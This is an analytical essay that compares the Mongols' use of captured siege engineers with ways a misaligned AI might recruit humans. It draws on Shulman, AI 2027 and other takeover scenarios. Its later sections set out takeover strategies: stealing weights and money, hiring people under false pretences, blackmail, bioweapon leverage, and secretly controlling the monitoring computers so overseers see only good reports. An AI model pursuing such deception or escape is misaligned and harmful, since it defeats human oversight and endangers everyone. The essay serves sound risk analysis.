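# Captured siege engineers and the human recruits of a misaligned AI: where the comparison fails

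## Captured engineers, AI recruits and how to test the comparison

In the thirteenth century the Mongols conquered an empire that stretched from northern China to Iraq and the Russian steppe. They broke the walls of many cities with machines they had not invented and at first did not know how to build. Engineers from the peoples they had conquered did much of this work. Some writers on AI risk expect something similar from a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such a system might need people to do what it could not do by itself, and it might find them among the people its plans would harm.

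In this comparison, the recruiter is the party that obtains the help, either the conqueror or the AI. A captured engineer is a specialist from a conquered or threatened people who builds or runs siege machines for the conqueror, whether forced, hired or won over. A recruit is a human whose work serves a misaligned AI's plan. An informed recruit knows that the work serves such an AI and for what purpose. An uninformed recruit does not know this and might mistake the job for ordinary contract work.

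### How the Mongols got their siege crews

At the start of the thirteenth century, the Mongols fought with much the same weapons that steppe nomads had carried for a thousand years, according to *The Circulation of Military Technology in the Mongolian Empire* (Allsen, 2002). They were horsemen, and few armies could match them in open country. But a cavalry charge cannot easily take a walled city, as *Mongol Siege Warfare on the Banks of the Euphrates* (Raphael, 2009) observes. The Mongols came to believe they would have to develop a siege train, the machines and crews that an army brings to attack fortifications.

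The Mongols' need for siege engineers became pressing in 1211, when Chinggis Khan invaded northern China and faced the walled cities of the Jin dynasty. That year a Chinese officer named Chang Pa-tu supervised the Mongol army's siege machines. Hsüeh T'a-la-hai came after him and commanded both the machines and the navy. From then on the Mongols regularly drew siege units from northern China, choosing people for skill and experience regardless of religion, status or origin.

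If the chroniclers are right, the Mongol siege corps soon grew very large. Henry Yule, the nineteenth-century editor of *The Book of Ser Marco Polo*, cites a Persian history that credits Chinggis with an engineer-in-chief and ten thousand catapult men. Round figures in medieval chronicles are somewhat suspect, but Chinese histories also mention Chinggis's artillery battalions. At the siege of the Jin capital Kaifeng in 1232, the Mongol general Sübedei had engines that threw quarters of millstones and smashed the battlements and watchtowers.

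The Mongols took unskilled labour in the same way. *Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire*, an essay in the Russian collection *Тахиййат*, quotes the Persian historian Juvaini on the fall of Bukhara. The Mongols drove the townspeople against their own citadel and filled its moat with rubble and bodies. Afterwards they spared the survivors and conscripted the fit men for the attack on Samarkand. Allsen describes how the Mongols, who had little experience at sea, mobilized Chinese and Korean sailors and shipbuilders. The resulting navy was crucial in defeating the Southern Song, which still ruled southern China and was the region's major sea power.

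The best-known summons of siege specialists came in 1252 or 1253, when the Great Khan Möngke sent his brother Hülegü to conquer Persia and Iraq. Messengers went to northern China and brought back a thousand households of catapult men, naphtha throwers (who hurled burning oil) and crossbowmen. Juvaini, quoted in Beach Combing (2018), wrote that they could widen the eye of a needle with a stone. *Mongol Invasion and Chinese Immigrants in the Il-khanate* (Chen 2019) identifies them as an artillery unit under Guo Kan, whose father and grandfather had held similar commands. Guo Kan fought against the Ismaili fortresses of northern Iran and then at Baghdad, which fell in 1258. He later went home to China, but some of his men did not. The wars in western Asia continued, and catapult crews bombarded Aleppo and Mosul. The unit settled in Iran, where it became the largest group of Chinese migrants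 in the early years of Mongol rule.

The Mongols took these skills wherever they campaigned. The ditches, stockades and earthworks of Russia and eastern Europe were very vulnerable to methods the Mongols had developed against much stronger fortifications in China and Central Asia. Still, specialists did not guarantee success. Raphael describes how a series of later Mongol sieges went worse and worse against the border strongholds of the Mamluks, the rulers of Egypt and Syria.

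### The engineers at Xiangyang

The most famous case involves the counterweight trebuchet. Its long pole pivots on an axle at the top of a scaffold, with a short arm on one side and a long arm on the other. A sling at the end of the long arm holds the stone. Pulling the short arm down swings the long arm up, and the sling hurls the stone. In the older traction type, men pulled the short arm down with ropes. According to *Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire*, a 250-man team could throw a 90-pound stone 33 yards, which left the team well within range of archers who could pierce armour at 50 yards. In the counterweight type, a heavy falling weight pulls the arm down instead. Ten to fifteen men could operate one, and it had a range of about 200 yards.

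Xiangyang and its sister city Fancheng faced each other across the Han River and guarded the way into Song territory. Kublai, Möngke's brother and successor, began the siege in 1268. The defenders had widened the moat to keep the older catapults at a distance, and after nearly three years both cities were still holding out. In 1271 a Uighur general at the siege urged Kublai to send to the West for engineers who could build machines to throw 150-pound stones, promising that the place would soon fall with their help.

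Kublai passed the request to his nephew Abaqa, who ruled Mongol Persia. Abaqa sent two men, whom the official history of the Yuan, Kublai's dynasty, names as 'Ala al-Din and Isma'il. According to the translation in the sinologist Paul Pelliot's *Notes on Marco Polo*, they travelled post-haste with their families to the capital, at what is now Beijing. The court gave them an official residence, and they set up a large catapult in front of the Five Gates as a demonstration. Kublai gave them military rank, and late in 1272 they reached the camp at Xiangyang.

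According to the Chinese account that Yule summarizes, the shot weighed about 166 pounds and sank seven or eight feet into the ground, and the noise alone alarmed the garrison. Mongol troops stormed Fancheng, and Xiangyang surrendered some weeks later, in March 1273. Kublai had set up a standing Muslim siege unit within a few years of the two engineers' arrival.

Other versions of the story credit different engineers. The Persian historian Rashid al-Din credited an engineer from Damascus or Baalbek, whose three sons and their workmen built seven great machines. Marco Polo credited his father, his uncle and himself, although, as Yule points out, the Polos cannot have reached Kublai's court before the end of 1274. Pelliot had no doubt that the Chinese and Persian accounts describe the same event, because the names of two of the sons match. In all the accounts, the engineers came from the West.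 On Pelliot's reading of the place names, 'Ala al-Din was from Mayyafariqin, a town with good catapult-makers, and Isma'il was from Aleppo. Hülegü's armies had taken both places a little over a decade before.

It is harder to settle how much the engineers added. Yule found only machines that men worked with ropes in old Chinese pictures of catapults, and concluded that the counterweight was probably the new feature from the West. *Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire* describes both types as in use in China by the early 1200s. If that is right, the idea was already available to Kublai in 1271, but he lacked people who could build a very large counterweight machine that worked. The blockade also contributed a good deal to the victory. By the time the new machines arrived, the Mongols had cut the two cities off by land and river for years, and relief forces had failed repeatedly.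 The trebuchets ended the siege, but hunger and isolation might have ended it later anyway.

The record is also lopsided. Rashid al-Din was a minister of the Mongol rulers of Persia and Juvaini an official under them, so neither had much reason to dwell on unwilling service. Chen notes that craftsmen had low social status and left few written traces. 'Ala al-Din and Isma'il are exceptions. Raphael says both received great honour, and each has a biography in the Yuan history. The careers of two men whom the court chose to celebrate are not a reliable guide to how the thousand households lived.

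### The comparison as an argument

Little published work deals with siege engineers and AI together. The closest is *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), a blog post by Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI risk. It looks at three conquerors who defeated far larger societies with small forces of their own. Hernán Cortés made his final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The allies mostly supplied manpower, whereas the Mongols' engineers supplied technical skill, but in both cases the conqueror won with the help of local people.

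Kokotajlo recounts that the Spanish later broke their treaties and subjugated their former allies. People who foresee such an ending face a commitment problem. They do not believe the recruiter's promise, because the recruiter will later be able to break it without consequences.

The engineer version of the argument has no standard statement. Reconstructed with its steps in the open, it runs like this:

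1. The Mongols lacked a skill that they needed in order to take walled cities.
2. People in the lands they conquered had that skill.
3. The Mongols got some of those people to work for them, kept them at it, and took cities with their help.
4. A misaligned AI may lack something that it needs in order to prevail against human opposition, and humans have it.
5. Whatever let the Mongols get and keep such help, or something that would do the same job, would be available to the AI.
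6. So a misaligned AI could get what it lacks from humans and use it against them.

The history supports the first three premises fairly well, but the people who supplied the Mongols' siege skill were often not the people it was used against. Northern Chinese crews served against Baghdad, and engineers from Syria and upper Mesopotamia bombarded a city in southern China, thousands of miles from their homes. An AI whose plans threatened all of humanity would have no such distant third party to use its recruits against.

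The fourth premise depends on what AI systems can do. The fifth matters most because it extends the argument from Kublai's engineers to an AI's recruits. Someone could accept every fact about Xiangyang and still reject the conclusion by arguing that Kublai had ways of getting and keeping engineers that no AI would have.

The conclusion is also limited to what an AI could do, with no estimate of how likely that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes between arguments from analogy meant to raise the probability of a claim and those meant only to show that a claim deserves investigation. Kokotajlo treats the conquistador cases as suggestive but adds that the set "doesn't prove anything about AI", which fits the second, more cautious use. The engineer argument can hardly support more than that, since it compares a handful of sieges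 with a kind of system about which much remains unknown.

### When a difference counts

Most of the differences between a Mongol khan and a computer program are irrelevant to the comparison, and so are most of the similarities. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave a joke example in which "has the same colour as", said of swans, behaves logically just like "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but nobody should infer that congruent line segments do. Adding up similarities and subtracting differences therefore can't establish whether an analogy holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nobody has yet found an acceptable general rule for valid inference by analogy. Philosophers have instead produced a set of criteria about relevance.

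Mary Hesse, whose 1966 book on models in science shaped the later debate, held that a feature can be carried over from the familiar case only if it is causally connected there to the features the two cases share. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarizes her view as one in which causal relations connect the features within each case. Hesse added that an analogy fails if the new case lacks something essential to the old one. For example, physicists once modelled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid, which is conserved as it flows. When they discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy became unacceptable by her standard.

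"Essential" is a slippery word, though. A box differs from a rectangle in plenty of essential ways, and yet it is reasonable to guess, from the fact that a square encloses the most area for a given perimeter, that a cube encloses the most volume for a given surface. Paul Bartha's account of 2010 handles this by tying relevance to the particular inference. First, explain why the result holds in the familiar case. Then pick out the features that the explanation uses. Last, check whether any of those features is known to have no counterpart in the new case. A missing one is what Bartha calls a critical disanalogy. (A disanalogy in general is a difference between two compared cases that weakens an inference from one to the other.)

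For the engineers, this means that a difference between the Mongols and a misaligned AI counts against the comparison only if the feature the AI would lack helped produce what happened under the Mongols. In geometry we could check this against a proof, but here we have to infer it from incomplete chronicles. Two examples show how the test works.

Captured engineers and an AI's recruits would probably be paid in different forms, but the form of payment doesn't help explain the result. The Yuan court paid 'Ala al-Din and Isma'il partly in kind, by housing them. Makers of bows, swords and other arms in the early empire were supposed to receive drafts on the provinces, according to Rashid al-Din, whom Allsen cites. An AI would more probably send a bank transfer. If Kublai had given the two engineers silver instead of a house, they would have built the same machine, and Fancheng would have fallen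 on about the same day. Whether they got any reward at all is a separate question that could matter.

A Mongol commander could kill an engineer for leaving. An AI without soldiers or police could not do the same to a recruit, at least at first. If fear of death helped keep the engineers at their machines, then without it some might have slipped away, and the Mongols would have had fewer crews and perhaps captured fewer cities. The threat would then be part of the explanation for the outcome, and because the AI has no equivalent, the fifth premise would be doubtful. A defender of the comparison could deny that fear kept the engineers there, since men with a residence and military rank may have stayed for the sake of both. A defender could also argue that a substitute, such as blackmail or steady money, would hold a recruit just as firmly.

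The test also implies that some differences strengthen the conclusion drawn from a comparison, because they remove an obstacle. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple life exists on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and in that respect less like Antarctica, but the case for life then is stronger because cold is an obstacle to life. Similarly, an engineer who knew he was helping the Mongols destroy a city had a reason to refuse, and a recruit who doesn't know what the work is for lacks that reason. If such knowledge was an obstacle for the Mongols, its absence makes the AI's task easier than theirs.

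Five differences are serious candidates. Several of them turn on control, the recruiter's power to reward and punish a recruit and to prevent escape.

- The Mongols lacked a craft, while a capable AI might know the craft perfectly well and lack hands, or the legal standing to sign a lease.
- The Mongols generally had control over an engineer's homeland before they asked for his work, while an AI would have to find recruits before it controlled anyone.
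- An engineer in a Mongol camp knew who his master was, while a recruit might believe that the client was an ordinary company.
- An engineer could expect life to go on under the conqueror, while a recruit who learned that the plan endangered everyone might turn to refusal (declining the work), reporting (telling someone able to act on it) or defection (leaving the recruiter to help its opponents).
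- A Mongol army besieged a city in plain view, while an AI that people could still shut down might have to keep its whole plan secret, and every additional recruit is one more person who could give it away.

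## Three views of how much the differences matter

People can accept all five differences and still disagree about what follows. Critics of the comparison conclude that a misaligned AI could not get the kind of help the Mongols got. Defenders think it would get that help by other means. Other writers imply that a patient AI would not need captured experts, because it could let people build everything it required in the ordinary course of business.

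Nobody seems to have set out these positions as replies to the siege-engineer argument. Parts of each are in print, mostly in general work on AI takeover, and the rest is reconstruction. The positions also don't correspond to three camps. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman gave an unusually concrete account of takeover, which includes some of the best material for the critics. He described how an AI might hire people, threaten them and bargain with them, and also how it might not need to do any of this. His estimate of the odds of a forcible takeover varied from day to day, but was around one in four or one in five.

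### The differences break the comparison

Chinggis Khan had an army before he had siege engineers, whereas a misaligned AI would start as software on computers that other people own and can switch off. Shulman concedes that this is a real weakness, because giant server farms are limited in number and easy to identify, and people could destroy them at any time until the AI had machinery of its own. Copying itself elsewhere might not help much at first. His example is a model whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, fill 80 terabytes. The leading chips he had in mind held 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory, so a single copy would need 500 to 1,000 of them. An AI could pack some of its abilities into a smaller model, but not all of them.

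The AI would also have to plot while people graded its work. Training adjusts an AI system toward whatever its evaluators rate highly, so a rebellious one would have to keep producing good work on request. In Shulman's example, this includes good plans for suppressing a robot rebellion. He thinks no human coup or revolution has ever faced a constraint like that.

Dependence on people should also make the AI a weak bargainer. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes this hope to argue against it, and quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who wrote in 2022 that people keep their bargaining power at work and in politics as long as they remain indispensable. In bargaining theory, each side's share depends on its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. In the textbook case of two equally skilled bargainers, each gets that amount plus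 half of what the deal adds.

Suppose cooperation between people and an AI is worth 100. Without a deal, people would have 50 and the AI, cut off from electricity and new chips, would have 10. The deal adds 40, which they split equally, so people end up with 70 and the AI with 30. But the theory doesn't require these no-deal amounts, called disagreement points, to stay where they started. If robots later raised the AI's disagreement point to 50 and people's fell to 10, the AI would get 70 and people 30. The critics' argument therefore holds only if the AI continues to depend on people.

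*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026) is a debate between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee about when AI systems could keep increasing their own numbers if every human died. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thinks that point is nearly imminent. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, believes it might never come. If Lee is right, an AI that destroyed humanity would also lose its supply of spare parts.

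The recruits' position is different too. An engineer in a town the Mongols had taken could not appeal to its old rulers, because they had lost. An AI's recruit would live under a working government, with police, courts and an army that were not under the AI's control. That government would presumably want to stay in charge. Patel raised a version of this point with Shulman when he wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. He hoped that even China and Russia would refuse such a bargain.

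The critics' most interesting argument builds on the commitment problem, which arises when a party cannot make promises that others believe. A party can escape the problem by making a commitment, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines as binding itself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or would leave it worse off. Contracts and constitutions help parties do this, and their absence can do great harm. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), repression or civil war may be the only recourse when a ruling elite cannot make believable promises.

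A misaligned AI might offer a chip engineer a safe place in the world after its victory. By then it would no longer need chip engineers, no court could enforce the bargain, and keeping its word would use at least some land and electricity. The offer is therefore worthless, even if the AI would gladly bind itself when making it.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes the same difficulty as a two-period game between a person named Alice and an AGI (an artificial general intelligence, able to do roughly the range of things people can do). The AGI does better if Alice cooperates in the first period, and it promises to reward her in the second. But by then it will have no incentive to do so, so Alice doesn't believe the promise, and the AGI ends up worse off than if it could have bound itself to keep it. Its threats can fail too, because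 punishing Alice after she has refused may bring it no benefit.

Kublai could have broken his word to 'Ala al-Din and Isma'il as easily as a misaligned AI could break its word to its recruits, but he had more cities to take and would need siege engineers again. A takeover would happen only once, and the AI would never need recruits afterward. The two engineers were also attacking a distant city, whereas a takeover would affect everybody, so an informed recruit would be helping to attack their own society.

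That last argument, about informed recruits who share the danger, is a reconstruction. The theory of commitment problems is well established, and the story of Alice applies it to an AGI, but the claim that a recruit would refuse for this reason has no standard published defence. In print, Lee does defend lasting dependence, and Patel defends the good sense of governments. Shulman makes the points about server farms and supervision but doesn't think they settle the matter. The reconstructed argument is strong against an AI that recruits people openly, but much weaker against one that never tells them who the client is.

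### An AI could get help by other means

The defenders reply that an AI could replace what Kublai had with something else, as the fifth premise of the engineer argument allows.

Money and disguise are the obvious ways for an AI to recruit people without facing the commitment problem. Shulman pointed out that the government of North Korea steals money around the world, though its hacking abilities are far weaker than those of the United States or China. An AI with much better abilities could steal cryptocurrency that is hard to trace, contact people electronically and hire them "under false appearances", criminals included. Patel objected that somebody has to open the bank account, and that the financial system is full of delays and checks. Shulman granted that nobody builds a national army by stealing tens of billions of dollars. He meant various quiet, illegal jobs that an AI could get done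 early on, when it has a lot of knowledge but few resources. People who take these jobs only have to believe that the client will pay them. The commitment problem doesn't arise because the AI promises them nothing about the fate of humanity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a similar story in their 2025 book on superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide, an AI named Sable steals its own weights from the company that made it and obtains 2,000 processors through some mixture of fraud, theft and blackmail. Its copies get remote freelance work, using AI-generated video to pass the interviews. They befriend isolated people, give sophisticated tools to criminal organisations and bribe researchers. A human go-between puts advanced robots in a remote barn. Almost none of these people know what they are part of.

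For years, Sable needs workers to keep the data centres running, though androids gradually replace them. So when it engineers a pandemic that weakens human control, it wants to choose who survives. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the details as illustration and predict only the ending, in which humanity loses. The story is useful here mainly as a list of jobs an AI might want people to do, and of ways to get people to do them without explaining why.

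Shulman suggests that an AI without an army could use a biological weapon instead. Such weapons need less heavy equipment than nuclear ones, so they would suit an attacker with a lot of knowledge and no factories. A government might not dare to destroy the server farms if it thought most of its citizens would die in return. Patel suggested that a government would rather lose most of its people than lose all power to an AI. Shulman answered that the government would be choosing between certain death now and an offer that might be honest. He also imagined an AI that held the only protection against the weapon and gave it to those who surrendered.

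An AI that could visibly protect its helpers would weaken the argument from shared danger, which is that nobody gains by helping if everyone faces the same fate. The helpers would be in less danger than everyone else, and they would receive part of their reward immediately. That is a horrible bargain, but it is easier to believe than a promise about the distant future.

In Shulman's account, an escaped AI might also bribe governments, offering its technology to countries that have fallen behind in the AI race in exchange for server farms or robot factories. He acknowledges that trust would be a problem. The AI could partly address it by providing things whose benefits a government can check at once, and by pointing out that a rival might accept if this government refuses. A few allies might be enough, because an AI that improved its allies' weapons and targeting would need fewer allies. He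 adds that people resist persuasion, so he emphasizes combining it with money, threats and technology.

Patel answered his own objection about stupid governments in two ways. The AI could pretend to be the Yakuza, the Japanese crime syndicates, needing a server farm that Amazon won't rent them. Or it could be as good a politician as Lyndon Johnson, who for decades convinced segregationists that he was on their side, took their help as he rose, and as president did more for civil rights than almost anyone. His backers were shrewd and dealt with him in person for years.

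*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a more recent scenario, describes an AI that recruits states under its own name. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Kokotajlo belongs, published it in early 2026 as a variation on its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. The US government shuts down an AI named Agent-4 because experts judge it more likely than not to be misaligned. Agent-4 has already smuggled out copies of itself, and it now spreads its weights across the internet and writes to political leaders in several dozen countries. It tells them that they are right not to trust it completely, but that they should trust the Americans even less. It also tells them that they may watch everything it does and shut it down whenever they like.

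The United States threatens sanctions, and offers a safer AI to countries that accept inspections. More than a dozen governments turn this down and start using Agent-4, cautiously, for low-stakes tasks. Within weeks, as tensions rise, many of them put it in charge of targeting for drones and missiles. These governments are unusual recruits because they know who the client is and have heard the warning, but don't quite believe it and are more afraid of somebody else.

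The scenario also partly supports the critics. Even with its host countries and an allied Chinese AI, Agent-4 puts the chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, and it settles for a share of outer space. One reason is that human support, and the computing power that comes with it, goes largely to a rival AI that is on humanity's side. Kokotajlo commented that events felt a bit too fast and optimistic to him.

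According to Shulman, an AI might act early and expose itself, rather than hide and grow stronger, because it expects newer models to replace it or because somebody could discover it while it waits. Competition between several misaligned AIs would add to the pressure. If each of them hopes to take over, one might do better by seizing lightly guarded data centres before it is strong enough to win alone, with human allies making up the difference. Cortés also moved before he was sure of winning, because he did not want to leave the Aztecs to some other Spaniard. On this reasoning, human recruits matter most in an early and uncertain period, when the AIs are strong enough to try but not to be confident of winning. An AI in that position might also resort to terror, which would be pointless for one that could win easily.

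An AI that needs allies also has a reason to make its promises trustworthy. The paper about Alice suggests that an AGI could modify its own utility function, the measure of what it wants, so that breaking a promise would count as a loss. If people knew that it could do this and had chosen not to, they would learn something from that too. Reputation could also help, since publicly cheating one partner would put off the next. But people can't easily check what an AI has done to its own goals. In AI Futures Project's scenario, world leaders mistakenly trust a treaty-enforcing AI whose real purposes they can't see. A good reputation also stops being useful to an AI once it has finished recruiting.

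Some people might help without being promised anything. One person might share the AI's aims, or think an AI would rule better than the people now in power. Another might not care about its aims but help out of love for the AI, after years in which it was their closest companion. Neither is helping in exchange for a safe place afterwards, so neither has to worry about whether the AI will keep its word. Kublai had to use whatever specialists he could find, but an AI that talks to millions of people every day could look for the few who are both useful and devoted. Nobody knows how many would go through with it once they understood the plan. This seems the most speculative part of the defenders' case, though a small number of people in the right jobs would be enough to make it matter.

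### A capable AI could simply wait

In the other branch of Shulman's account, the AI doesn't recruit anybody. It has quietly taken over the computers that are supposed to monitor it, so people see only good reports. They keep building chip factories and robots because these are profitable, and automated armies because they don't trust other countries to hold back. The takeover might then consist of the army disobeying an order. Shulman treats hiring, threats and foreign alliances as routes for an AI that has some reason not to wait for this.

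*AI 2027* has the fullest published version of this view. It describes the danger as humans voluntarily giving autonomy to AIs that only seem aligned, until the AIs have enough hard power to disempower humanity. Agent-4 first appeared in this scenario, where it makes no attempt to escape from its data centre. As long as it looks trustworthy, its developers will keep giving it more responsibility, including the design of its successor, Agent-5. Agent-5 then wins over officials with excellent advice and ordinary corporate lobbying. *AI 2027* says the story would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical lobbyist.

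The United States and China then set up special economic zones for new factories. Very high salaries attract workers who have lost their jobs to AI. Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of construction. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. The two countries' AIs agree on a joint successor. The successor waits until 2030, when the robot economy no longer needs people, and then kills them.

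In the economic zones, unlike at Xiangyang, the expertise comes from the AI rather than its recruits. Its designs are generations ahead of anything human engineers could produce, and people do the manual work until robots can. The AI also doesn't need a sham company or a stolen bank account. The employer is real, the wages are legal and the government is eager for the factories to open. A worker with doubts about the project could report them to the authorities, but the authorities are also the project's customer.

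Some people in *AI 2027* do see the danger. The intelligence agencies worry mainly that a rogue AI might escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary, which is close to what Shulman describes, but the AI that eventually takes over is the one advising their own government. Earlier, the safety team finds evidence that Agent-4 is working against its developers. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, which leads to a public uproar and subpoenas from Congress. An oversight committee then votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

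This is a story whose writers chose the vote, and they also wrote an ending in which the committee slows down and people stay in control. The case for waiting also depends on robots getting good enough. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thinks it plausible that within five to ten years there will be a population of AIs able to survive, reproduce and grow without humans. If Lee is right and that point never comes, an AI could wait for decades and still need people to repair its power stations. It would also have to avoid being found out or replaced while it waited, and those risks might drive it to recruit people early.

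A defender of the comparison could fairly answer that the factory workers are recruits too, since their work serves the AI's plan. But the engineer argument barely applies to them. The AI does not need to acquire scarce skills or secure their loyalty, because governments and employers have organised the work for their own reasons.

### Five questions on which the views part

1. Does an AI need human experts, or only hands and legal standing? The critics need it to depend on skilled people who are hard to replace and likely to notice what they are building. If it mostly needs someone to sign a lease or bolt parts together, hiring people under a false name becomes much easier, which helps the defenders. Anyone who expects the AI to wait has to assume that it can supply the expertise itself, and that robots will in time supply the hands.

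2. Did the Mongols' power over the engineers come before their service, and did they need that power to get it? The critics need a yes to both parts. The defenders can accept that the power came first, provided that pay and rank would have been enough, or that an AI could replace the power with money, blackmail or threats. The answer hardly matters if the AI waits, because its workers have ordinary employers.

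3. Do recruits know whom they serve? The defenders need most of them not to know, or to be told and not believe it. An AI that waits has to keep nearly everyone mistaken about its loyalties for years, heads of government included. For the critics, it is essential that the truth comes out while people can still act on it.

4. What do specialists do once they understand the stakes? The critics expect most of them to refuse and some to report what they know. The defenders can live with a high rate of refusal, as long as enough people carry on out of greed, fear or conviction. The waiting strategy works if understanding comes too late, or if the people who understand lose the argument, as the safety team does in *AI 2027*.

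5. How many recruits can keep a secret, and does one report suffice to stop the plan? The critics' case is best if the plan needs many informed people and the authorities act on the first credible warning. The defenders need a small circle, or a larger one in which each person knows only a fragment. An AI that waits may have no human accomplices who could give it away, but its own behaviour still could, and then it needs the authorities to hesitate.

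## Does an AI need human experts, or hands and legal standing?

Chinggis Khan had more than enough horsemen to surround a city, but at first he had nobody who could break its walls. A misaligned AI in 2026 would have roughly the opposite problem. It would know, or could work out, how to build many things, but it couldn't do the physical work or rent a site for it. If so, it would also need different people. Kublai had to send to Persia for two siege engineers, while an AI might manage with almost anyone who could follow instructions.

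### How much AI systems know

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to METR (2026). Written questions suit a language model, though, and a harder test of practical expertise is whether its advice works on a real machine. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a small test of this kind from August 2025, in which Anthropic asked eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, to program four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. One team of four could use Anthropic's model Claude, and the other four could not. On the tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

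Claude couldn't do the job alone at that point, because it got stuck on connecting to the robot. Ten months later, a newer model could do most of it. In *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 without a human team. In under ten minutes, it finished the four tasks that both teams had completed, which had taken the team with Claude about three hours and the other team about six. This time a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved commands. Claude still couldn't control the robot finely enough to bring the ball back, which people using a handheld controller had managed with some practice.

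Laboratory science is less tidy. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks. Its premise is that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which the polished figures in papers tend to leave out. OpenAI still lists areas where its models fall short. So an AI might sometimes want an experienced person's judgement, but it would rarely need it as much as a cavalry army needed siege engineers to take a walled city.

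### What still takes a person

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes early cases in which an AI designs experiments and people carry them out. In an earlier Anthropic project, Claude similarly ran a small shop in the company's office while people did the physical work. Construction and maintenance would need more people for longer, to pour concrete, replace failed parts in a data centre and drive the spares there.

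Courts and banks generally treat an AI system as something that people own or use, not as a person who can own things. An AI can draft a lease, but the tenant has to be a person or a company, and a company has people who answer for it. The same is true of bank accounts and most licences. Hardly anyone could build the siege machine Kublai wanted, but for ordinary purposes nearly any adult could sign for an AI, so it would have billions of people to choose from.

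Access to guarded sites is harder to get. An untrained courier with a badge can open a badge-controlled door, but employers give badges, ordering rights and security clearances to people they have checked, sometimes over years, and coaching can't give someone a ten-year employment record.

### Trials of coached novices

If an AI could talk beginners through skilled work, it would need far fewer experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial of this, held in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together model part of a virology laboratory's work. All of them had the internet, and a randomly chosen half also had the leading AI models of the time,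 with the safety filters off.

Access to AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps. Pooling the data, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from modestly less likely to 2.6 times as likely. Because far fewer people finished than expected, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing.

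Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching somebody work conveys skills that are hard to put into words. The AI users also lost some of their confidence in the AI over the weeks. These findings seem to favour the critics, whose argument requires an AI to depend on people with real training.

But the physical work may not have been the main problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports on a reanalysis of the participants' notebooks and AI conversations by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. In one task, people had to make a plan on a computer before starting work at the bench. By the original scoring, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had made their last attempt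 with a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41%.

The models' bad advice therefore contributed to the weak result. The 29 may also have been the more capable participants, in which case the others would have done worse at the bench even with a good plan. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the old mistakes, but another trial would have to show that better advice leads to better work by beginners.

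Beginners gain a lot from AI on tasks that involve no bench work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI access raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. But people don't necessarily keep what they gain. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems. About half the participants had an AI assistant that had the answers, which the researchers then removed without warning. People who had used the assistant did worse on the next problems than those who never had it, and gave up more readily.

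Two other experiments had similar results. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that AI help improved people's results in a game while they had it, but gave them no reliable advantage once they played alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's scores on logic puzzles with AI overstated how well they could do afterwards without it. Fractions and puzzles are very different from welding, and someone who spent months on a real job would presumably learn something. But a worker who follows instructions one step at a time may gain little skill.

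### A worker who is easy to replace

Coached recruits would in some ways be more like the townspeople of Bukhara than like 'Ala al-Din and Isma'il. The Mongols needed people to fill a moat with rubble, and anyone fit enough could do it. With good coaching, an AI could also use untrained people for work that used to require training.

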